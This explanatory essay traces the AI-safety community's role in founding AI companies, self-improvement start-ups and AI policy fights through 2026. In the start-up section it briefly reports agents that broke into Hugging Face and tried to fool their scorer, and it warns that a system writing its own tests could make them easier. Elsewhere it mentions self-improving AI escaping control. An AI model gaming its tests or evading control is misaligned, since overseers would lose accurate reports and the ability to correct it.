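People who expected fast progress in AI may also have helped to cause it. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly any investors would consider the idea, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted everyone to stop developing AGI, but much of his account is documented.

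### How three companies began

The link is most direct at DeepMind. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, got Thiel's attention by talking about bishops and knights, and Thiel became the company's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk also bought shares before Google acquired DeepMind in January 2014. Newspapers put the price at between $400 million and $650 million.

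DeepMind probably got started more out of hope than fear, since Thiel was paying people who promised to build general AI. But some of those involved were also worried about AI. Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, and Musk said he had invested to keep an eye on the technology.

The fear is easier to document at OpenAI. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That May he emailed Musk that he doubted anyone could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In December they and several others announced OpenAI with $1 billion in pledges, of which donors eventually gave about $135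 million. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

These emails, which became public in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, are better evidence than memories because the founders wrote them at the time. Still, Altman knew that Musk was afraid of AI, and anyone asking Musk for money had reason to emphasize its dangers.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Several had worked on GPT-3, then the most capable language model, and they no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle GPT-3's successors well. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, led the second, of $580 million, in April 2022. His company FTX and its sister companies supplied about $500 million of that, which was about 70% of the $704 million raised in the two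 rounds.

| Company | On record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel, who invested | Nobody else would have paid for it until much later |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Altman and Musk did not want Google to build general AI first | They would not have started a laboratory out of ambition alone |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX were early investors | The founders could not have raised the money elsewhere |

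The inference about Anthropic is the weakest. Its founders were already famous in the industry for GPT-3, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt joined the first round, and Google and Amazon later invested billions. The inference about DeepMind is more plausible, because in 2010 most investors and many academics thought general AI was a subject for cranks.

Distrust also spread from one company to the next. Musk and Altman didn't trust Google with general AI, and the Amodeis didn't trust Altman. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Founders tend to think they are trustworthy, so those who believe that whoever builds the first superintelligence will decide everyone's future have a strong reason to build it themselves.

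### Altman's removal in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Many commentators blamed effective altruism. Of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of the British arm of Effective Ventures. The other two, Sutskever and the entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo, had no such positions in the movement.

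The board's stated reasons for removing Altman concerned his honesty more than the risk of human extinction. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and that it had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days afterwards and was himself worried about AI, said that the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review in 2024 found that the removal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

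Directors who think a product could kill everyone probably mind being misled by its maker more than other directors would, so their beliefs may still have mattered. But if they hoped to slow the company down, they failed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

### Would it have happened anyway?

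People who think the community made little difference can point to major advances in deep learning in which it played little part. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network on two gaming graphics cards and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google, which already had a deep learning team, bought the three researchers' company the next year. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. None of this work required a fear of extinction, and once the methods worked and computing got cheaper, advertising and software companies had ordinary commercial reasons to pay for more.

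The reply is that somebody has to spend the money before the result looks likely. Google had the transformer, the chips and a similar chatbot, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 and released ChatGPT to the public, after which Google hurried to catch up.

Safety researchers also supplied part of the technique. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, who wanted AI to do what people intend, published a way to train a system on people's judgements about which of two attempts is better. OpenAI later used the method to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Christiano has argued that holding the method back would mostly have delayed the surge of interest, and that progress would have been faster once somebody else found it.

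Researchers moved for similar reasons. Fortune (2024) described Anthropic as benefiting most from researchers' wish to work somewhere that takes the dangers seriously, and noted that Leike was not the first OpenAI leader to move there. But a move from one frontier company to another doesn't increase the number of people working in the field. Anthropic's reputation for taking the dangers seriously speeds up the field only if it attracts people who would otherwise have stayed out, and we don't know how many such people there are.

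Conviction could change when a model is built without changing the outcome. Suppose a certain model costs $9 million to train today, and that cost falls threefold each year. A company that expects to change the world will pay $9 million now. An ordinary company will pay only $1 million, so it will build the same model two years later. If other companies spend more because of the early model, later advances will also come sooner.

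Whether two years matter depends on what people would have done with them. Someone who thinks safety researchers were using the time well will regret losing it. Altman argued in 2023 that an early start is safer, because progress will be more gradual if it begins while computing power is scarce. This is a reasonable argument for starting early, but not for buying as many chips as possible afterwards, as OpenAI has done.

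The community probably had the most influence in 2010, when a single introduction could decide whether a company got its first investor, and its influence shrank as other funding arrived. It seems plausible that the community advanced the field by a few years, but much less plausible that there would be no race today without Yudkowsky.

### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked for the FTX Future Fund and then on a safety team at OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputes. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that became the best-known statement of the intelligence explosion as a business forecast. It argues as follows:

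1. The computing power that companies use to train their best models grows about threefold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it go about three times as far. Together that is a tenfold improvement every year.
2. If this continues from GPT-4, released in 2023, it is "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher.
3. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one. Threefold a year for ten years is a gain of nearly 60,000 times.
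4. The attempt will require computing clusters that cost up to a trillion dollars, along with the power stations to run them, and governments will eventually take charge.

The third step is Good's argument with numbers added. It is the most doubtful step, because millions of automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Aschenbrenner discusses this bottleneck and expects it to slow the automated researchers but not stop them.

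An investor can profit from the idea of an intelligence explosion without accepting it. If the people who run AI companies believe it, they will buy chips and electricity, and anyone who owns shares in the suppliers will profit even if the explosion never comes. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund on this basis and named it after his essay "Situational Awareness". Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. By the summer of 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion and held shares in chip and power companies and a stake in Anthropic. It had gained 47% after fees in six months, compared with about 6% for the main American share index.

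He was right, or lucky, about spending. His case also best fits the critics' charge that the idea serves those who hold it. He left a safety team after warning about lax security, then got rich, or at least made his clients richer, from the race he had described. But he published the forecast before the profits came, and anyone could have read it and bought the same shares.

### Four start-ups that sell the loop

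In 2026 investors began to fund self-improvement directly. Four young companies raised large sums for it, and each means something different by the term.

| Company | Raised in 2026 | What its AI is meant to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Ricursive Intelligence | $300 million, January | The design of the chips that AI runs on |
| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million, May | Its own code, and the systems that train and run it |
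| Mirendil | $200 million, June | Models that customers build for their own problems |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion, December | Its own models and infrastructure, then science and engineering |

Ricursive, whose name differs from Recursive's by one letter, was worth $4 billion after its funding round, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented it. Its founders helped create the neural network that Alphabet uses in designing its AI chips, and they want to offer similar technology to other companies. This is the chip technology loop in Forethought's scheme, which is slow because manufacturers have to make each new chip before it can help design the next.

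Recursive is closest to what Good had in mind. Its lead investor, Alphabet's venture fund GV, summarizes the argument in *Recursive Superintelligence*: "AI is code, and now AI can code." The system is supposed to find its own weaknesses, write tests for them and rewrite its code to do better. The first goal is to apply the ability of "50,000 PhDs" to AI research.

The slogan leaves out most of the difficulty. Programmers write the code that trains a model, but the model's abilities are in billions of numbers that training produces, and nobody can improve those by editing them like a program. An AI that rewrites its training code has to retrain the model to find out whether the change helped, which takes chips and time. Letting a system write its own tests is also dangerous, because it could improve its scores by making the tests easier, much as the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried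 to fool their scorer.

Recursive had no product and fewer than 30 employees when it announced its funding round, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). Peter Norvig, the textbook author who spoke at the Singularity Summits, advises it.

Mirendil's founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, came from Anthropic, where Mehta had helped start automating the company's own research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026). They left after about a year. Dina (2026), in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*, explains that the big companies use AI to build better AI but forbid their customers to do the same. Mirendil wants to sell that ability to outsiders. A university biology laboratory, for example, could have AI design and train a model of a drug's target without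 employing a machine-learning team.

This is a sensible product, but it need not be recursive. If Mirendil's system builds a good biology model, that model doesn't then improve the system that built it. The company's investors want more. In *Mirendil*, written for the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, Hamid (2026) says that models are now doing meaningful AI research ("Not assisting. Doing it") and that a laboratory that automates the loop will have something that can improve itself towards any goal.

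In August, Jeff Dean left his post as Google's chief scientist to found Discovery Loop with three colleagues. In December, Dean (2026) reported in *Our Seed Round* that the company's 43 people had already run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which AI agents work on parts of its models and infrastructure. He didn't say how many of the loops improved anything. He also claimed that his staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he didn't name.

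More than 200 individuals invested in Discovery Loop, a company working on self-improving AI. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity, and Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are absurd. Investing in the company evidently doesn't require a particular view of the danger.

We also can't infer from a company's price that its investors expect an explosion. Recursive's investors valued it at $4.65 billion. Suppose it would be worth $1 trillion if its plan worked and nothing otherwise. A one in 215 chance of success would then justify the price, before allowing for the years of waiting and the new shares the company will have to issue. If the delay and the new shares cut the value of the investors' stake to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, they need a chance of about one in 54. Venture capitalists often accept odds far worse than a coin toss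 if the possible return is large.

Open Philanthropy reasoned in much the same way when it funded AI safety. Both calculations multiply a small probability by an enormous outcome. But an investor in Recursive gains if the loop works and loses only the money invested if it doesn't, while everyone else bears the risk that it works badly.

The four rounds add up to $2.35 billion. That is about sixteen times what Asya's team at Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, and more than eight times what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety between 2015 and 2023. If all three of Coefficient's AI teams gave as much as Asya's, the start-ups would still have raised five times the teams' combined giving, though they will spend it over several years. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That is about 35 times what the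 four start-ups raised together.

### What leaders say has begun

In the summer of 2026, Altman and Musk declared that we were already in the singularity. Company leaders have since made narrower claims that are easier to check. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over DeepMind from Hassabis in August, told the *Financial Times* in November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's growing abilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that he meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. A Taiwanese account of the interview, *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), adds that people will still supervise the process, in case systems more capable than humans get out of control.

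Anthropic goes further and, according to Axios, expects that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Its co-founder Jack Clark, one of the leading believers in an intelligence explosion, estimated the chance that some system will be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involvement at 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. That leaves a 40% chance that it will take longer.

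The evidence that leaders and journalists cite comes in several kinds:

- **Code.** Anthropic says that Claude writes most of its code.
- **Efficiency.** OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a better way to divide work among the cores of a graphics chip, which made the company's models produce text more than 20% faster, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026).
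- **Discovery.** OpenAI told officials in Washington that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.
- **Pace.** Google released four new Gemini models within a few months.

The 20% efficiency gain is the clearest example of AI improving the system it runs on. But an explosion depends on whether later gains grow or shrink, and one gain can't show that.

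The mathematics shows that models can have original ideas, which sceptics had doubted, but proving a theorem differs from deciding which experiment will produce a better model. The release schedule is the weakest evidence, because a company can release models more often if it has more chips and staff, or if it decides to sell its models in more sizes.

If recursive self-improvement only means that an AI system contributes to making its successor more capable, Kavukcuoglu is right that it has begun. But people have used computers to design better computers for decades, and only the amount of work the AI does is new. An explosion would require the AI's contribution to keep growing without people becoming the bottleneck. Leaders who use "recursive self-improvement" for both can make a true statement about current AI development sound like a prediction of an explosion.

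Companies also have reasons to make this claim. Researchers want to work on exciting projects, and investors pay more for a lead that grows by itself. In May, before any of the summer's claims, The Next Web pointed out that a company whose AI speeds up its own research would in theory pull further ahead of its rivals with every cycle.

### Should worried people work there?

The founding of Anthropic made the question of whether the warnings sped up AI development relevant to the careers of people who fear an intelligence explosion. Perhaps they should stay away from AI companies if joining one speeds up the race, but if the race will happen regardless, perhaps they should be present when decisions are made.

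Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy examining the case for worrying about AI, and he joined despite accepting much of the argument against doing so. He thinks there is at least a one-in-ten chance that companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to build superintelligence yet.

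He joined anyway because he thinks the world is better with Anthropic than without it. He argues that a frontier company can set an example in testing for dangers, publish evidence of them, and support regulation with more credibility than an outsider. He guesses that these benefits outweigh what Anthropic adds to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He says his decision does not depend on that guess, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. He also thought the job suited him, and he wanted to see at first hand what he had been writing about.

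Carlsmith went through the usual objections to working at Anthropic. He accepted that the company already employs too much of the field's talent and that he was making this worse. To protect his freedom to write, he agreed with the company that he would need approval only for writing about his work there. He worried that colleagues might change his mind for bad reasons, but he did not want to rule out learning from them.

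Readers pressed him hardest about money. If he owned shares, advising Anthropic to drop out of the race could cost him a fortune. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give some of the money away and partly for his own security and freedom. An employee who already held shares replied that they had almost no effect on his judgement, and another reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Someone else suggested that having friends who all believe the same thing biases people more than equity does, which would apply equally to people who work at MIRI.

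Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning, came to the opposite conclusion. In an October 2026 open letter, Bengio (2026) asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He wrote that for years he had mistakenly told himself that the dangers were remote and that others would deal with them, because he needed to believe this to continue with work he loved. He suspects people at the companies are doing something similar.

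He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with shipping the next model. He rejects the claim that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that only it can be trusted to get there first. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, describing a mood of "almost resignation" among colleagues who expected the race to continue whatever they did. The week before, Bengio had briefed the United Nations Security Council alongside Altman and Amodei, and noticed that their speeches were very similar to his.

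Bengio is recruiting these people for LawZero as well as advising them. He founded the nonprofit to try to build AI that won't deceive its users, and the governments of Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it. He is open about recruiting, and it doesn't make his argument wrong, but his former students should read the letter as carefully as they would a job offer from Anthropic.

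The dispute became a public campaign in November, when the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic listed its shares. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) lists the organisers' further charges that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its promises to pause on its own, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

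The list of signatories would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier. Nate Soares of MIRI signed, and so did Émile Torres, who has spent years attacking the ideas MIRI stands for and is listed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". Guillaume Verdon, who wants people to build AI as fast as possible, and Bill McKibben, who spoke at the first Singularity Summit, also signed. They can't all think that Anthropic is moving too quickly, but they share a dislike of a company that claims moral authority for doing what its rivals do.

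Some signatories also compete with Anthropic, including a co-founder of xAI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are racing too, yet the statement condemns only Anthropic by name, on the grounds that it alone presents itself as a safety company. Reserving the harshest criticism for the company that made promises risks teaching other companies not to make any. The organisers can answer that Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts staff and money, so people ought to know whether it is deserved.

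In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026), who posts on LessWrong as So8res, says he has no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everybody because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. But he thinks that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By this standard, a company that says it can't stop AI development should spend a great deal of its effort trying to slow it down.

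Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks too many AI companies have no wish to slow down. He believes Anthropic's critics are wrong to assume that every company would like to slow down but is afraid to go first. He thinks the companies that don't want to slow down would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire its most ambitious researchers.

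The argument between the two sides is partly about how many people would leave. If one safety researcher resigns, the company will hire the next-best candidate and lose little, so that person may well do more good by staying. If most safety researchers at every frontier company resigned in the same month, the companies could not replace them quickly and would have to delay their models or release them with much less testing. It is hard to predict which they would choose. There is some evidence that insiders who stay to run safety tests can make a company wait. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests.

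## Government and elections: is the community's influence out of proportion?

Donors who worried about AI paid for people to advise governments, because a government can give a company orders while a safety researcher can only offer advice. They began doing this years before most voters had heard of self-improving machines. Critics think this gave a field of about a thousand people far more say over public policy than it deserved.

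### Fellows and think tanks in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people who know about AI or biotechnology and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. The reasoning, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, was that lawmakers had struggled to keep up with social media and would struggle with AI too. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy provided the first $2.9 million.

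In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, wrote that the funder was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong, because Horizon had announced that summer that its new fellows were starting work in Congress and federal agencies, and the Daily Caller News Foundation reproduced the announcement in a hostile story. Still, few voters would have known who was paying the fellows briefing their senators.

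Critics also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI and had close ties to Anthropic's founders. Horizon says in its defence that its fellows work for the offices that host them. A particular law is hard to trace to a fellow, because an office that asks for an AI expert is already interested in AI. For example, effective altruists have supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, but national security hawks have supported them independently.

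Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic assessment, reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. This figure has the same weakness as the training programmes' success rates, because people who apply for a policy fellowship usually want a career in policy.

Open Philanthropy spent much more on think tanks. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Ben Buchanan, a CSET project director, went to work in the White House and became President Biden's AI adviser. Georgetown kept paying him, and the federal government reimbursed it each month. The government often borrows university experts on these terms,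 so the arrangement shows that CSET's people were close to power, but not that a donor was secretly paying a White House official.

The best-documented case is RAND, a large think tank that gets more than half its money from the federal government. Open Philanthropy gave it $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. In October of that year Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies to tell the government when they were training very powerful models and to share their safety test results. In December Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for that section.

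RAND's president, Jason Matheny, acknowledged that RAND had helped with Biden's executive order on AI days before Biden signed it. A spokesman said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Another response, reported in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), was that RAND exists to research important topics and share that research.

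In 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the fullest version of the charge in a letter to Matheny. He pointed out that Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic and sat on Horizon's board, and that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. The overlap is real, but the official testified only six weeks before the order, when drafting must have been well under way, so we can't tell which text influenced the other. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI.

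Even so, people whose work a donor had funded helped write a rule that matched the donor's concerns. The rule ended when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### Bletchley Park and *AI 2027*

In Britain the idea reached the government through advisers, and taxpayers provided the money. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". The next month he chose Ian Hogarth to run a £100 million taskforce. Hogarth was an investor who had just written an article against the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Another investor, Matt Clifford, helped prepare the international summit Sunak held at Bletchley Park that November.

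Two decisions closely fit the advisers' concerns. The summit focused on misuse of the most advanced models and loss of control over them, and the taskforce became a permanent institute that tests such models. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* counts the institute and Biden's order among the successes of the movement's "inside game". Not everyone at the summit liked its priorities. Wang quotes Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asking whether a faked explicit photograph from an abusive partner is not "existential" for the woman it shows.

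The advisers never got a law. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told his party's conference that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that Britain lacks the electricity and data centres to build one, and that its copyright rules make it illegal to train a frontier model there. He saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

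*AI 2027*, a scenario of an intelligence explosion, came out in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, wrote it with four others at the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit funded by donations. The donations paid for only a few people's time, yet Vice-President JD Vance said the next month that he had read it. But his administration kept trying to stop individual states from regulating AI, and no US government decision clearly resulted from the scenario.

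The community's influence on public debate is easier to see. By October 2026, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, was calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). We don't know whether he got the idea from *AI 2027*, but very few politicians had used the term two years earlier.

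### The money on each side

| Money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to Horizon, at its start | 2022 | $2.9 million |
| Open Philanthropy to RAND, for AI risk | 2023 | $16 million |
| Open Philanthropy to CSET | 2019 to 2021 | $97 million |
| Anthropic's federal lobbying | 2024 | $0.7 million |
| OpenAI's federal lobbying | 2024 | $1.8 million |
| Meta's federal lobbying, on all subjects | 2024 | $24 million |
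| Industry-backed committees on AI | 2026 elections | $27.9 million |
| Safety and populist committees on AI | 2026 elections | $44.4 million |

The amounts in the table aren't strictly comparable, because a lobbyist works for a client on particular bills, while CSET's grants paid for several years of research on topics from chips to the Chinese army. But they do rule out two popular accounts. AI start-ups spent little on lobbying until recently, so the donors were not a small group outspent by the industry on every front. Meta alone spent more on lobbying in one year than RAND and Horizon received in these grants, so the donors were not the only ones spending heavily to influence Washington either.

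Some published totals for the safety side are much larger. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, counted $5.9 billion that donors around Coefficient Giving had already spent. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the *New York Post*'s report of these figures deceptive. The $5.9 billion presumably includes a lot of spending on causes other than AI, such as malaria nets.

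The election figures come from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) and cover super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The main industry-backed super PAC, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It was meant to scare politicians away from regulating AI.

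By October 2026 the group had lost much of its support. Hashim and Irwin report that it received no new donations that quarter, that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI staff protested, and that another large donor regretted giving. The group had spent $8.2 million to defeat Alex Bores, a New York candidate who supported state AI safety laws. Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher, who then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI employees had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that backed him.

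Only part of the other side's $44.4 million was the AI safety community's money. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the main safety committees, so the best-known funder of the campaign for rules was a company those rules would bind. Teachers' unions and Democratic donors supported the populist committees, which care more about who controls AI than about extinction.

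Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered in the general election, and the populists' 11 targets all lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the cryptocurrency and AI industries together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning.

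These results are weak evidence about the power of money, because Democrats won by a landslide. A candidate's party predicts the outcomes much better than which side paid for the advertisements. Public First backed candidates from both parties. Of those Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. In one Florida district, Public First's Republican lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported.

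An exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a factor need not change anyone's choice, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Committees can also influence politicians in ways that election results don't show. A politician who has seen $8.2 million spent against Bores may quietly drop a bill, whichever side the money comes from.

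### The Coxon affair

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the thread at 169 million views five days later, 28 times as many as for a well-known resignation from OpenAI in 2024.

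Coxon's colleagues drew more attention to the story by agreeing with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". One polling firm found that the public's attention to AI rose more in a week than in the previous year.

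A week after the resignation, Ben Goertzel, who had left the Singularity Institute's circle long before over its fear of AI, offered another account of it. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that a committed "doomer" had gone into the industry and then chosen his moment to leave it, with help from a network that knew how to use the media. His evidence was as follows:

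- In 2021, before working on frontier models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics. It had reportedly received grants from effective altruist funds.
- In 2022 he received a scholarship of about $20,000 from the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, according to a conservative research group. Goertzel himself calls the exact figure "online gossip".
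- 80,000 Hours had for years advised people to change AI companies from within.
- Coxon told *TIME* that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project.

If these details are right, Coxon was probably worried about AI before he joined a frontier company. That matters because many readers took him for an ordinary programmer alarmed by the work itself. It doesn't show that anyone sent him there or planned his exit. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, and by the usual account Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested.

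There is some evidence of planning. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* notes that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story that same evening, which suggests that Coxon had spoken to the paper beforehand, as people seeking attention for an announcement often do. The news site Pirate Wires made a more serious claim in a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Unnamed sources said that a public relations firm with several AI safety clients was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said that he was not working with any outside organisation. If that is true, he misled people about the help he had, but the firm's bookings can't explain why 169 million people looked at a post.

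The attacks on Coxon and his allies also had organised support. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by Model Republic, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked after the resignation. Accounts with ties to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the White House were among the heaviest promoters. The White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

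Johnston's figures show that people with a financial or political interest took a large part in the backlash. They don't show how large, because he searched for accounts that were pushing the story. They also can't prove coordination, since opponents of regulation would all have had something to say about such a famous resignation that week, even without consulting each other. Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known links to the industry, including some on the left who think the fear is industry hype. He runs a group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, so he isn't a neutral judge of the companies' allies.

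Some of the criticism had little to do with AI. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR partly because its chief executive had argued for open borders, a view that is a poor guide to whether she can measure what a model does.

Each camp accused the other of running a paid campaign, and each could point to real money and connections. Neither accusation shows whether Coxon was right about the companies. Hubinger's agreement is better evidence on that point, because he worked there and had nothing obvious to gain by agreeing.

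### The charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law for frontier AI companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

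The term usually means that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks has long blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, and earlier in the year he launched an AI super PAC of his own, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Spelled out, the charge is something like this:

1. The rules would be expensive to follow.
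2. Large companies could afford them more easily than small ones.
3. The rules would therefore protect Anthropic and its largest rivals from competition.
4. Anthropic has the money and the friends to get such rules passed and to influence how officials apply them.
5. So the proposal serves Anthropic, and the government should reject it.

The first two premises are often true of regulation. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion, and 20% of the budget of one that spends $100 million.

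The usual reply is that the law would apply only to the most capable models, so a small company would pay nothing. But if the law covered every model as good as today's best, falling costs would bring small companies under it within a few years. A threshold that rose with the frontier would avoid this, but it would also exempt dangerous models once more capable ones existed. People who think today's best models are nearly safe can accept that more easily.

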